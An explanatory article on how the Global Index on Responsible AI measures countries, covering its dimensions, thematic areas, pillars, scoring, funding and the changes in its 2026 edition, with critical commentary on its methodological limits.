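# How the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI Measured Countries: Dimensions, Pillars, Thematic Areas and Scoring

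## What the index set out to measure and how its evidence was gathered

The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks countries by what they are doing to make artificial intelligence (AI) respect human rights. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research centre in South Africa, published the first edition in June 2024 and a second in July 2026. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), the report on the first edition, scored 138 countries and jurisdictions, 41 of them in Africa, from 0 to 100. The Netherlands scored highest, at 86.16, and two thirds of the countries scored 25 or less.

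Researchers gathered evidence on 19 thematic areas in three dimensions. In each area, they looked for government frameworks (such as laws and strategies), government actions, and the work of non-state actors such as universities. These three kinds of evidence across 19 areas make up the 57 indicators mentioned in Paris Peace Forum's *The largest study on responsible AI is out* (2024). The index team used the indicators to compute one adjusted score per country.

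### Where it came from and who paid

The project began before the centre existed, at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town. Rachel Adams, who led the work there, set out the plan in *Designing a Rights-Based Global Index on Responsible AI* (March 2022). Four months earlier, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI after two years of consultation. No earlier set of AI principles had that kind of backing. Adams wanted to find out what those governments then did about the Recommendation, so she planned to turn its values, principles and policy areas into things a researcher could check in any country.

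Adams and colleagues complain that most accounts of what governments should do came from Europe and North America, and that few people had collected evidence on what governments elsewhere were actually doing. They call their index the first tool to set globally relevant benchmarks for responsible AI and assess countries against them. This claim is somewhat overstated, since the Center for AI and Digital Policy had rated and ranked the AI policies of 30 countries on 12 metrics in 2021, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). The 2024 index mainly expanded coverage, to more than four times as many countries, with a local researcher in each.

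According to Paris Peace Forum's *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2022), the project set up a core team and an expert advisory committee, then piloted the method in ten countries before the full survey. The pilot ran through 11 regional research hubs, local institutes that support data collection in their part of the world. *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (2024), by IDFI, the Georgian institute that served as the hub for Eastern Europe and Central Asia, gives the number of hubs as 16. The index's 2024 report lists 16 collaborating organisations, so IDFI is probably counting every partner as a hub. The funded project started in December 2022, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Working with researchers to build a global index on responsible AI*. Adams and Fola Adeleke founded the Global Center on AI Governance in early 2024, shortly before it published the results.

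The main grant, just under 3 million Canadian dollars over 27 months, came from the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public funder, and Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, according to IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. It also had to cover a small-grants programme for the Global South. USAID, the American aid agency, added a grant. IDRC's *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* also credits France, through the Paris Peace Forum. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024* thanks the British foreign ministry and leaves out USAID, perhaps because it also covers a series of follow-up reports on the same data. All four governments were themselves assessed and finished in the top ten, with the United Kingdom fourth, the United States fifth, France eighth and Canada ninth. Nothing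 published suggests that a funder influenced the scores.

### What "responsible AI" means here

Adams and colleagues call AI responsible when the people who design, develop, deploy and govern it respect and protect all human rights and uphold the principles of AI ethics. These duties apply at every stage of a system's life and along the whole value chain. Everyone involved in a country's AI has to take responsibility for the human, social and environmental effects of their decisions. The use of AI should also be proportionate to its purpose and meet the technological needs of the people it is for.

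Adams explained in 2022 that the index starts from human rights, and not from ethics alone, because governments had already agreed to those rights. By her count, more than 170 countries have ratified the main human rights instruments, so an index built on rights measures a government against norms it has accepted. Rights also assign duties to particular groups, which makes the word "responsible" more specific. Governments must pass laws and provide remedies, companies must respect rights across their supply chains, and civil society monitors both.

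She took the standard objections seriously. Treaties that a country never writes into domestic law are hard to enforce, companies have historically had few direct human rights duties, and post-colonial critics ask whose idea of the human these rights assume. She answered the last objection mainly by proposing to consult women's groups, indigenous scholars and people in the Global South before fixing the indicators.

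The 2024 method left out two ideas from the 2022 plan. The first was meant to make the index fair to poor countries. Under international law on economic and social rights, states are expected to do what they can with the resources they have, a principle called progressive realisation. Adams proposed applying this principle by judging countries in three tiers, for low, middle and high resources. The 2024 edition has no such tiers and scores Chad and Germany on the same scale from 0 to 100. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that governments should be expected to give AI governance low priority where people use little AI, but the scores do not adjust for this.

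The 2024 survey also left out the planned indicators of outcomes for people, such as the number of AI-related complaints that reach a human rights body. It covers the conditions in place and the actions under way instead.

### What the index leaves out

So the index measures a country's effort. Adams and colleagues say they did not assess how far the AI systems in a country meet responsible-AI standards, or what big technology and AI companies do in different parts of the world and with what effects. They also did not grade the quality of the laws, programmes and initiatives they found, and relied on indirect measures of it instead.

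Because of these exclusions, a country could score well for having an impact-assessment rule, a redress procedure and active university ethics centres, even while its police use a face recognition system that misidentifies people every week. A country with no rules and hardly any AI would score near zero, even if AI had harmed nobody there.

In 2022 Adams called corporate accountability a "critical component" of responsible AI and pointed to Facebook's role in the Myanmar genocide. The 2024 index, however, includes companies only as non-state actors that can contribute to responsible AI, and its researchers identified over 350 private-sector actors with activities in the field. A company's ethics initiative can raise its country's score, but a scandal at the same company cannot lower it. I don't think this omission was careless, since auditing systems or companies in 138 countries would be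 a far bigger project than reading those countries' laws and policies.

### From researcher to reviewed questionnaire

Countries were chosen first, on practical grounds. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) explain in *Índice Global sobre IA Responsable*, the Spanish edition of the report, that they included countries where they could hire a qualified researcher and where their network already had partners. Governments had no say in the selection. This produced wide coverage with some odd gaps, and IDFI notes that Russia and Turkey are missing. The report's figure of 67 percent of "the world's countries" scoring 25 or less therefore refers to 92 of the 138 countries assessed.

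One researcher working in each country completed a survey of 1,862 questions, 98 for each of the 19 thematic areas. Across all 138 countries, that is about 257,000 questions. The standard questionnaire makes the countries comparable, but completing it is demanding because one person has to find and understand material on subjects including children's rights, competition law, public procurement and technical safety.

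Georgia shows the kind of evidence behind the answers. It had no national AI policy, but IDFI reports that the president of the National Bank had issued an order on managing the risks of statistical and AI models. The order applies only to finance, yet it supplied the government evidence in five of the nine governance areas and one of the seven human rights areas. Georgia also had a data protection law with a right to contest automated decisions. The law uses the term "automatic means" and never mentions AI, but IDFI treats it as relevant because the wording is broad enough to include AI. That seems right, though a stricter researcher in another country could have decided differently about a similar law.

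Reviewers were responsible for catching such differences. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024) gives the clearest account of their work. LIRNEasia, a Sri Lankan research organisation, was one of the two Asian hubs and supervised researchers in 15 countries. It guided the researchers while they worked, then read each completed questionnaire and approved or rejected it using guidelines for regional team leaders. Approved questionnaires went to reviewers, and LIRNEasia took their comments back to the researchers until each submission was in order. Adams and colleagues add that a global team of quality assessors reviewed all the data.

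This is a serious process for a survey of this size, but how well it worked is harder to judge. The report does not show how many questionnaires the hubs rejected, or how often two people coding the same country would have agreed. Measuring agreement would have required a separate test, because each country had only one researcher. The second edition seems to have kept to a similar scale, with 135 countries and a network of 135 regional experts, according to African Wireless Communications (2026).

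The index covered activities that took place between 1 November 2021 and 1 November 2023. Some accounts, including the Spanish edition, read as if the researchers filled in the survey during those two years, but they could not have, because the design paper dates from March 2022 and the pilot came later still. The period opens in the month UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation, and most countries scored highly on international cooperation by citing that adoption. The report applies the dates somewhat loosely. One of its showcase examples, a challenge to police face recognition in India, starts with a court petition from May 2021.

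### When a government publishes little

Researchers outside government can record only what they can find, which is mostly public material such as laws, strategies, press releases, project pages, and reports by universities and campaign groups. If two governments run the same course to teach officials how to buy AI systems responsibly, but one puts the syllabus online and the other publishes nothing about it, the first country scores higher for the same conduct because only its researcher has evidence of a government action.

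The same problem can inflate scores. A government with a good communications office leaves more evidence than one that does the work quietly, and a strategy document is easy to publish.

How much this matters depends on the subject. Redress and public participation require publication, because people can't use a complaints procedure they have never heard of. But an unpublished training course still trains people, and an unpublished security test still finds flaws. For the anti-corruption group's index of corruption risk in defence ministries, Transparency International Defence & Security's *Methodology* treats a lack of transparency as no less serious a risk than a lack of the structure itself. The group also invites governments to review their assessment and send in more information. Its index deliberately measures secrecy, while the responsible AI index does not separate secrecy from inaction.

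Missing evidence matters most at the bottom of the ranking. Of the 25 countries ranked 101st to 125th, 22 score zero for government frameworks. Most of those zeros are probably right, because governments normally publish their laws. A low score for government actions is less certain, because a ministry may have done very little or may have done more than its website shows.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that any index depends on available and accessible data, and that cultural and political biases can leave parts of the picture incomplete. They also describe a trade-off between making the design broad enough for very different countries and making it specific enough to compare them fairly. Their main safeguards are the in-country researchers and the review. The researchers are the better defence against this particular bias because they are more likely to know which ministry to look at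 and to read the language it publishes in. Review helps less because a reviewer can check a document that a researcher submitted much more easily than notice one that the researcher never found.

The team published the country data openly, which at least lets people in each country spot what is missing. Corrections had to wait for the next edition. Adams and colleagues promised that edition for early 2025, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Open Call* (2025) moved the date to May 2026, and it came out in July 2026.

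## The three dimensions, 19 thematic areas and 57 indicators

The index groups its 19 thematic areas into three dimensions: responsible AI governance, human rights and AI, and responsible AI capacities. The dimensions have no questions of their own. Each area is assessed on three kinds of evidence, called pillars (frameworks, actions and non-state actors). Each combination of an area and a pillar is an indicator, which gives 19 × 3 = 57 indicators.

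Brazil's evidence on impact assessments shows how one area produces three indicators. Adams and colleagues report that Brazil's national AI strategy stresses safety, human rights and environmental impact assessments, so it counts as a government framework. Brazil was also debating a bill with a section on impact assessments. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) write in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* that the 2024 method treated draft laws as government actions. An independent research institute published an analysis of impact assessments under the bill, which counts as non-state evidence.

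The three indicators in an area can give very different results. On gender equality, 24 countries had a framework and 37 had a government initiative, while 67 had at least one non-state actor working on the subject.

Sources differ on how many indicators the index has. *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) counts 19, while Paris Peace Forum counts 57. Both counts make sense, because Adams and colleagues define a thematic area as a "composite indicator", meaning one built from other indicators. Each area has 98 survey questions, so each of the 57 indicators rests on about 33 answers.

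### The 19 areas

*Strengthening AI governance* (Kumar, Upadhyay and Ramsamy, 2025), a reanalysis of the index's data, lists only 18 of the 19 thematic areas. It includes nine governance areas, six human rights areas and three capacities, but omits public participation and awareness. This looks like a slip, because the paper also reports 57 indicators, and 18 areas with three indicators each would give 54.

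The missing area belongs to the human rights dimension. Puerta Pereira lists it between data protection and bias. IDFI, the Georgian hub, counts seven human rights areas, which brings the total to 19.

The formal definitions are on the index's website. The informal descriptions below draw on the examples in Adams and colleagues' report and on the UNESCO principles behind many of the areas.

| Dimension | Thematic area | What a country needs to have or do |
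|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI governance | National AI policy | Have a national strategy or policy for AI |
| | Impact assessments | Study how AI systems affect people |
| | Human oversight and determination | Let people step in and keep the final decision |
| | Responsibility and accountability | Make someone answerable for each system, and make systems auditable |
| | Proportionality and do no harm | Limit AI to legitimate aims and to what those aims need |
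| | Public procurement | Set standards for the AI that government buys |
| | Transparency and explainability | Let people know how AI systems work and reach results |
| | Access to remedy and redress | Give people a way to complain, correct errors and get compensation |
| | Safety, accuracy and reliability | Set technical standards and test that systems work |
| Human rights and AI | Gender equality | Act against gender bias and include women in AI |
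| | Data protection and privacy | Protect the personal data that AI systems use |
| | Public participation and awareness | Consult the public on AI and teach people about it |
| | Bias and unfair discrimination | Find and prevent discriminatory results |
| | Children's rights | Protect children from harm by AI |
| | Labour protection and right to work | Protect workers whom AI manages or may replace |
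| | Cultural and linguistic diversity | Support local languages and cultures in AI |
| Responsible AI capacities | Competition authorities | Have the competition regulator deal with AI |
| | Public sector skills development | Train officials in responsible AI |
| | International cooperation | Take part in international agreements and bodies on AI |

### Three areas that are easy to confuse

Impact assessments, proportionality and safety all concern harm from AI systems. Suppose a police force wants to buy a face recognition system. The area called safety, accuracy and reliability covers whether the system works, including how often it picks out the wrong person. Proportionality covers whether the police should use it at all, or only for serious crimes. Even a system that never made a mistake would be a disproportionate way to catch people who skip train fares. An impact assessment is a procedure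 for studying the system's likely effects on people, ideally before the police sign the contract.

The evidence on safety is mostly technical. Under guidelines the United Arab Emirates adopted in 2022, organisations should check how their systems behave in unexpected circumstances, keep data up to date, and document their tests so that others can reproduce the results. Only 34 countries had a framework on technical safety and security standards.

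For impact assessments, a researcher would look for a rule requiring them, official guidance on how to do them, or an assessment that a government has carried out. A 2022 Greek law requires employers to assess the impact of the AI they use on staff. Adams and colleagues present it as an example of labour protection, but it fits here as well. Forty-three countries had frameworks that provide for impact assessments.

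Evidence of proportionality must show limits on how AI is used. The closest example in the 2024 report is the Indian court case about the lack of legal safeguards to keep police use of face recognition accountable and proportionate. A law restricting live face recognition to serious crimes or a ban on social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour) would be more direct evidence.

These areas overlap in practice. Adeleke and colleagues summarise UNESCO's proportionality principle as using AI only for legitimate aims, "with thorough risk assessment", so a rule on risk assessment could support two areas. Researchers could also cite one document in several areas, and Georgia's researchers cited the National Bank order as evidence in six. A broad AI law could therefore raise a country's score for safety, proportionality and impact assessments.

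That's fair if the law covers all three subjects, but it means the 19 areas provide fewer than 19 independent pieces of information. Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between countries' scores for data protection and transparency, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shared documents probably explain only part of this, because rich, well-staffed governments tend to do more in every area.

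### Why privacy is a right and procurement is governance

The definitions of the human rights and governance dimensions overlap, since both mention rights. In Puerta Pereira's summary, the human rights dimension covers the steps countries take to protect, promote and respect the rights that AI affects, and the governance dimension covers how far national governance upholds "effective and rights-preserving practices".

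The difference is probably that some thematic areas start from a human right, while others start from a way of protecting rights. Privacy is a right under Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Government procurement is not itself a human right, but a well-written tender can protect several rights at once. Chile's standard bidding documents for government AI projects, for example, include instructions for suppliers to use fairness metrics, propose extra data protection measures and analyse their systems for bias.

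This explanation does not fit access to remedy and redress. Adeleke and colleagues point out that Articles 8 to 11 of the same declaration cover due process and remedies, yet the 2024 index classes remedy as a governance area. Adams and colleagues also discuss impact assessments, redress and procurement in their chapter on protecting human rights, although the index places all three under governance.

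How the areas are sorted into dimensions doesn't affect a country's overall score, which averages all 19 areas regardless of dimension. But it does matter when someone quotes a country's human rights score. Access to a remedy is a large part of a right's value, and that score leaves out whether people can get one when AI violates their rights.

### Does "capacities" measure capacity?

This dimension is meant to show whether a state has the capacities it needs to advance responsible AI. Training officials clearly belongs here, and a competition authority that works on AI shows some capacity in at least one institution. Including international cooperation is harder to justify, since a government can sign an agreement without having staff to carry it out.

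Adams and colleagues offer a reason to include it. They found that UNESCO's work was the main mechanism for building national capacity in responsible AI. So cooperation can lead to capacity, but a country that has joined a capacity-building effort may not have built much yet.

Scores also differ widely across the three areas. In the report's chart of area scores, which appears to run from highest to lowest, international cooperation comes first and competition authorities come last. A country's average across the three is therefore a poor measure of what its government can do.

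International cooperation scored highest in every region, largely because of the UNESCO Recommendation. Researchers in almost every country could cite its adoption and a commitment to its implementation tools, even if they had nothing else to report. Some countries also belonged to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that had 29 members, or took part in regional agreements such as the Santiago Declaration in Latin America and the Caribbean.

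Kumar and colleagues split the countries into three groups by level of development, and their averages show how much this area helped at the bottom:

| Group | International cooperation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Developed | 79.56 | 64.16 |
| Developing | 52.21 | 28.46 |
| Underdeveloped | 17.56 | 2.86 |

The lowest group averaged zero on both children's rights and accountability. If area scores combine the pillars the same way as the overall score, international cooperation alone accounted for about a third of that group's points (17.56 ÷ 19 = 0.92, out of 2.86). These figures may be unreliable, because Kumar and colleagues also give 79.56 as the average for Europe and may have mislabelled one of the two averages.

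Countries clearly didn't all get the same marks for adoption, or the groups' scores would be much closer together. Still, nearly all governments share this commitment, so it is poor evidence of which ones are serious about it. For the weakest countries, a good result in this area may reflect a vote in Paris in 2021 and very little action since.

### What the second edition changed

The team rebuilt this structure for 2026, with five dimensions and 38 indicators. Inclusion and Diversity covers the groups that AI is most likely to harm or exclude, and Ethics and Sustainability covers fair, accountable and environmentally sustainable AI. Labour and Skills covers preparing people for an AI economy and protecting them at work. Trust and Safety covers safeguards against harm and misuse, and AI Use in Public Service covers governments' own use of AI.

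These dimensions are divided by subject, which avoids most of the boundary problems of 2024. Public service now covers both procurement and the training of officials, and Trust and Safety covers impact assessments, safety and redress.

The drop from 57 indicators to 38 looks like a narrower index, but it mostly reflects a different way of counting. In 2024 every area had an indicator on every pillar, while in 2026 each indicator belongs to a single pillar:

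- 17 indicators cover government policy. Each combines frameworks with initiatives, so these 17 replace 38 government indicators from 2024 (19 areas × 2 pillars).
- Five cover civil society, in place of 19 on non-state actors. Universities and companies no longer have a place of their own.
- 15 use outside data on conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity.
- One records governments' use of AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

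To compare the two editions, Adeleke and colleagues match 13 of the 19 old areas to new indicators. Eight keep their names: gender equality, children's rights, cultural and linguistic diversity, human oversight and determination, impact assessments, public procurement, public sector skills development, and transparency and explainability. The list below gives the other five matched areas and the six they leave out.

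| 2024 thematic area | 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Access to remedy and redress | Access to Redress and Remedy |
| Bias and unfair discrimination | Fairness and Non-Discrimination |
| Safety, accuracy and reliability | Safety and Security |
| Labour protection and right to work | Two indicators: Labour Protections, and Reskilling and Upskilling Initiatives |
| National AI policy | Government mechanisms for including civil society organisations in AI policy |
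| Data protection and privacy | Left out of the comparison; now an indicator that uses outside data |
| Proportionality and do no harm | Left out; impact assessments, environmental impact and the unacceptable-risk indicator cover the UNESCO principle |
| Responsibility and accountability | Left out; transparency, redress and public disclosure cover the UNESCO principle |
| Public participation and awareness | Left out; AI Literacy and the civil society indicators cover parts of it |
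| Competition authorities | Left out, with no obvious successor |
| International cooperation | Left out, with no successor |

Some of these matches are loose. In 2024 a country did well on national AI policy if it had one, as 39 percent did. The matching 2026 indicator measures whether civil society has a say in that policy, which is a much harder test. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* that 54 percent of countries had a national policy or an equivalent, but only 27 percent had working mechanisms for giving civil society a say.

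Splitting the labour area was a clear improvement. In 2024 a reskilling programme could earn a country points under labour protection. The 2026 report counts reskilling and labour protection separately, and finds frameworks on reskilling in 72 countries but on labour protection in only 39.

Using outside data to measure data protection means researchers no longer have to decide whether a general privacy law counts as an AI law, as those in Georgia had to. But a general measure of data protection may not show whether a government has done anything about AI in particular.

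Four of the 17 policy indicators have no match in the 2024 edition: environmental impact, AI literacy, AI-facilitated misinformation and violence, and public disclosure of government algorithmic systems. The environment's absence from that first edition is surprising, because UNESCO's Recommendation devotes a policy area to it and the team's starting list of sources, the Global Center on AI Governance's *Frameworks and Tools on Responsible AI*, has a heading for "Environmental Impact and Sustainability". In 2026, 27 percent of countries had a framework on AI's environmental effects, and 36 percent had one on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. Public disclosure was the weakest policy indicator, with only 18 percent of countries requiring it.

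The unacceptable-risk indicator is the biggest change from 2024, because it can lower a country's score for its government's own conduct. Researchers looked for credible evidence of seven kinds of misuse, including biometric surveillance, social scoring and discriminatory public services. They found at least one case in 35 of the 135 countries, and the team deducts a penalty from those countries' final scores.

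Adams and colleagues also promised in 2024 that the second edition would include an area on people with disabilities. None of the 17 policy indicators is about disability.

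## The three pillars and the separation of commitments from implementation

A government can publish a strategy on AI and then do very little about it. The index team therefore collected evidence of commitments and evidence of government activity separately, and added a third category for work outside government. Adams and colleagues define the three pillars like this:

- Government frameworks are national or federal laws, regulations, policies, strategies and guidelines that address the implications of AI for a particular thematic area.
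- Government actions are steps by a national or federal government to develop or implement a framework. Government-led initiatives that advance the area also count, even where there is no framework.
- Non-state actors are universities, civil society organisations and private companies that are actively working on AI issues within the area.

A framework records what a government has committed to, and an action suggests that someone in government is acting on it. The index has a third pillar because Adams and colleagues think responsible AI depends on an "ecosystem" that includes academics and students who question the usual ideas about it.

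Both government pillars cover only the national level. A city's ban on police face recognition wouldn't count, and neither would an American state's law. This probably understates government action in federal countries, where states and provinces make a lot of the law.

Frameworks also differ in legal force. Courts or regulators can enforce a binding framework, such as a labour law, but not a strategy. According to Adeleke and colleagues, for the 2024 index the team mainly assessed whether a framework existed and how enforceable it was, and it inferred enforceability from the type of document.

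### Some hard cases

Kumar and colleagues describe a researcher's handbook with definitions, examples of qualifying evidence, and advice on where to find it. Some evidence is still hard to classify.

A national AI strategy with one paragraph on gender probably counts as a framework on gender equality, because one paragraph is enough to address the subject. It would also get much the same credit as a whole strategy on women and AI, since both are strategies. Adams and colleagues complain that many efforts are part of broad AI strategies that have no specific measures on subjects like gender equality. But the researchers didn't accept every strategy. About 54 countries (39 percent) had a national AI strategy and only 24 had any framework on gender and AI, so at least 30 of those strategies contained nothing on gender that counted.

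Even draft laws counted as government actions in 2024, because the definition of an action includes developing a framework. Adams and colleagues praise two bills, Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 and the Philippines' House Bill 7913, though they don't show how either affected its country's scores. The Philippine bill would let people choose a human alternative to an AI system where suitable, get prompt human help when a system fails, and challenge its effects on them. If enacted, it would be good evidence on both human oversight and redress.

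Until it passes, a bill is a poor sign of implementation. The actions pillar is supposed to show whether a government follows through on its commitments, and a bill is a commitment the country has not yet made. It may come from a single legislator and never reach a vote. Passing it could even leave a gap in the country's evidence for the actions pillar, because the bill would then count under the frameworks pillar and the country would need a new action to replace it.

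A programme with no framework behind it is easier to classify. Mexico's Ministry of Culture is the main researcher on Woolaroo, a project that uses machine learning to help preserve Mayan and Tepehua languages. This fits the definition of an action on cultural and linguistic diversity whether or not Mexico has a policy on the subject. That seems right, since a language project can help speakers without a policy. But it also means that an action doesn't have to implement a framework. A government with a strategy on automated hiring and an unrelated pilot on social insurance for delivery drivers would have evidence on both government pillars for labour protection.

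Some public bodies are also hard to assign to a single pillar. Morocco's National Council for Human Rights, for example, published a report warning of gender bias in algorithms. The council is a state institution, but it also monitors how well the state protects rights. It is unclear from the definitions whether such a report counts as a government action or the work of an outside critic.

### What the separate counts revealed

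The gender results show why it helps to count actions separately from frameworks. Governments in 37 countries had initiatives on gender and AI, but only 24 countries had frameworks, so at least 13 governments were acting without one. A survey of laws and strategies would have missed them. Non-state groups were active in 67 countries, and at least 30 of those had no government initiative. Researchers found 54 initiatives from civil society and 45 from academic institutions, including a study by Strathmore University in Kenya of gender bias in AI assistants.

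Many of these non-state actors criticize their governments. Pakistan's Center for Human Rights, for example, published a report on algorithmic decisions as a threat to equality. Such work counts as evidence for a country even when it describes what the government has failed to do. This makes sense for an index of a country's whole ecosystem, but it is a good reason not to read the overall score as a grade for the government.

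Of the 33 countries with a framework on labour protection, only 7 had an enforceable law, which workers can rely on in a dispute with an employer. The other 26 had non-binding strategies, policies or guidelines. Croatia amended its labour law in 2022 to give platform workers data protection rights and to require a human in the loop for automated decisions. Portugal's 2023 amendments give union representatives access to the criteria behind algorithmic decisions at work.

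Most national AI strategies also lack enforceability, according to *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024), the Global Center on AI Governance's press release for the first edition. Having a strategy didn't guarantee a good score either. Adams and colleagues found strategies in 79 percent of the 34 countries that scored between 25 and 50, which is about 27 countries, or half of all those with a strategy.

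The figures on technical safety allow a rough estimate of how many countries had both a framework and a government action. Adams and colleagues report that 34 countries had a framework and 38 had taken steps on safety, while 36 percent of all countries, or about 50, had done at least one of the two. If the 38 are the countries with a government action, as the wording suggests, then about 22 countries had both, roughly a third of the countries with a framework had no action, and about 16 countries had acted without a framework.

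Japan and Slovenia finished with similar overall scores but differed on the individual pillars. Japan scored fairly low on frameworks and high on actions, while Slovenia scored high on frameworks and much lower on actions. Adams and colleagues take this as evidence that there are many pathways to responsible AI.

The two government pillars carried equal weight, so a strong result on one could make up for a weak result on the other. Slovenia may have had commitments that it had not acted on, while some of Japan's programmes may have had no framework to keep them going after a change of government. These problems have different solutions, so someone advising either country would learn more from its pillar scores than from its total.

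### How well do actions stand in for implementation?

Adams and colleagues did not grade the quality of what they found, so they used data on government actions as "proxy metrics" for how well frameworks perform and adjusted the results with outside data on governance and freedoms. The press release describes the index less carefully, as measuring "the effectiveness of government policies".

The main objection is that the proxy shows activity but not effect, since researchers did not check whether an action had changed anything. Drafting a framework counts as an action, so a government can earn credit in this pillar while it is still deciding what to commit to. Researchers also assessed only one action in each thematic area, so a government with ten programmes on children's rights got credit for only one.

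Suppose two countries adopt the same guideline on impact assessments. One holds a workshop about it. The other makes every ministry publish an assessment before it buys an AI system, and cancels two purchases as a result. Both countries have a framework and an action, but only the second has done much to protect anyone. Kumar and colleagues similarly criticize the index for mainly measuring whether frameworks and related actions exist.

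A high score for actions is weak evidence that a policy works, but most governments don't publish enough to show whether a particular policy has left people better protected. The actions pillar is still useful because it showed which governments had acted on gender without a framework. It can also help identify countries worth asking about because they have a strategy but have taken no action.

### How the second edition assesses implementation

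Adeleke and colleagues say a central aim of the 2026 edition is to assess implementation better. Its new AI Policy pillar combines frameworks with initiatives. Researchers can assess up to two frameworks for each indicator and up to three government initiatives for each framework. They link initiatives to a framework where one exists, so an unrelated programme should no longer count as implementation. Where there is no framework, they can still record up to three initiatives.

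Researchers also check whether a framework provides for an implementing body, an implementation plan, a budget and monitoring. For laws, they check only for the body and the monitoring. Each indicator is worth up to 22 points:

| Evidence | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 (a guideline gets 7 and a draft gets 1) |
| Applies across sectors | 1 |
| Stakeholders consulted | 1 |
| Implementing body, plan, budget and monitoring | 1 for all of them together |
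| Coverage of the subject | 1 |
| Government initiatives | 6 (2 for each initiative) |

The evidence on implementation is clearly better than in 2024, but it counts for less in the score. In 2024, actions had the same weight as frameworks. Initiatives now supply at most 6 of the 22 points. The point for implementing bodies, budgets and so on brings the maximum for implementation to 7, which is less than a third of the total.

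This scoring is hard to reconcile with the aim of rewarding implementation. A guideline that covers its subject fully and applies across sectors and to both public and private bodies earns 9 points, even if the government never acts on it, while a government that runs three programmes without a framework earns 6.

The new scoring also barely penalizes a strategy that has only one paragraph on gender. Researchers now check how much of the subject a framework covers, but a thin paragraph loses less than one point out of 22 compared with a thorough chapter. Legal force has a small effect too. Where the scoring table separates binding and non-binding versions of the same type of document, their scores differ by one point.

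Drafts now count as frameworks if there is evidence that they were active during the study period, such as a public consultation or a debate in parliament. A draft can earn at most 3 points, which seems about right because it may never become law. When a country has two frameworks on a subject, the team averages their scores, so adding a 3-point draft to the 9-point guideline would cut the framework score to 6. A government could therefore lose points by starting work on a law, unless the instructions to researchers prevent this.

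Adeleke and colleagues say the third pillar was narrowed to civil society because of these groups' role in accountability and participation, and to reduce the researchers' workload. The change excluded a lot of evidence. In 2024, researchers identified more than 500 universities and academic institutions active in responsible AI, compared with more than 400 civil society organisations. Independent research organisations still count as civil society, but university research like the Kenyan study on AI assistants probably does not. The change also excluded company ethics initiatives, which is less of a loss.

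### What the 2026 figure of 55 percent means

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases with an active framework. The share was 66 percent in the Global North (developed economies) and 45 percent in the Global South (developing economies).

The 55 percent implementation figure is a share of cases, not of frameworks. A case is one country on one policy indicator, so a strategy that covers eight subjects counts eight times. Countries had frameworks in 42 percent of all possible cases, or about 960, but the researchers assessed only 376 separate frameworks.

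The test is also easy to pass, because one initiative is enough. Training courses and workshops were the most common kind of implementation, found in 70 countries. Only 28 countries had set up independent oversight bodies, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. Governments have probably put well under 55 percent of the frameworks seriously into practice.

Frameworks on gender and labour protection were less likely than average to show evidence of implementation. The number of countries with a framework on gender and AI rose from 24 to 55 between the editions, but only 24 of the 55 showed evidence of implementation. For labour protection, 46 percent of frameworks showed such evidence.

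Binding rules also spread unevenly. In the Global South, 78 percent of framework cases were non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North. Of the 76 cases in which a country gained enforceable rules since the first edition, 51 came from the European Union's AI Act. The team accepted EU law as a binding framework for all 21 member states in the survey, on up to ten indicators, but accepted only national initiatives as implementation. A member state could therefore gain several binding frameworks from EU law without having any implementation to count.

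### The penalty for misuse by governments

The size of the 2026 penalty depends on how many of the seven categories of misuse the researchers documented in a country. The team cut the final scores of the 35 affected countries by 4 percent for one category, 7 percent for two, 9 percent for three and 10 percent for four or more. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

The Netherlands had the highest average across the five dimensions, 77.2, but a 10 percent penalty reduced its score to 69.5 and it finished fifth. Norway had no penalty and came first with 75.3.

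China also lost 10 percent, according to the published scores, while Myanmar lost only 4 percent. These cuts are a poor guide to which governments do the most harm with AI. Researchers could record only one case per category, so a single face recognition project and a national surveillance system count the same. They also depended on public evidence, which is much easier to find in the Netherlands, where the government keeps a public register of its algorithms. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this bias may disadvantage more transparent countries, and that a country with serious violations may still score relatively well.

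Since the penalty is a percentage, it takes more points from high-scoring countries. The Netherlands lost 7.7 points and Myanmar lost about half a point. A government with documented misuse in all seven categories would still keep 90 percent of its score.

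## From survey answers to a country score

The 2024 edition had no penalty for misuse of AI, but it made a much larger adjustment of a different kind. The team multiplied each country's pillar scores by coefficients, which it built from outside data on governance and freedoms. A coefficient could remove up to three quarters of a pillar score. Adams and colleagues outline the calculation, and Kumar and colleagues supply some of the numbers. It had five steps:

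1. Turn the survey answers for each indicator into points.
2. Rescale each indicator to run from 0 to 100.
3. Average the 19 thematic areas within each pillar.
4. Multiply each pillar score by the country's coefficient for that pillar.
5. Add up the pillars, with weights of 40 percent for frameworks, 40 percent for actions and 20 percent for non-state actors.

Georgia's results confirm the weights. IDFI reports pillar scores of 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for actions and 16.69 for non-state actors:

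0.4 × 28.30 + 0.4 × 7.93 + 0.2 × 16.69 = 17.83

That is Georgia's overall score, so its published pillar scores must already include the coefficients. This makes them harder to interpret, because a low score for actions can result from few actions, a low coefficient or both.

Kumar and colleagues put the coefficients before the averaging, but with one coefficient per pillar, the order makes no difference. Multiplying 19 numbers by 0.8 and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging them and then multiplying by 0.8.

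### Points, rescaling and missing data

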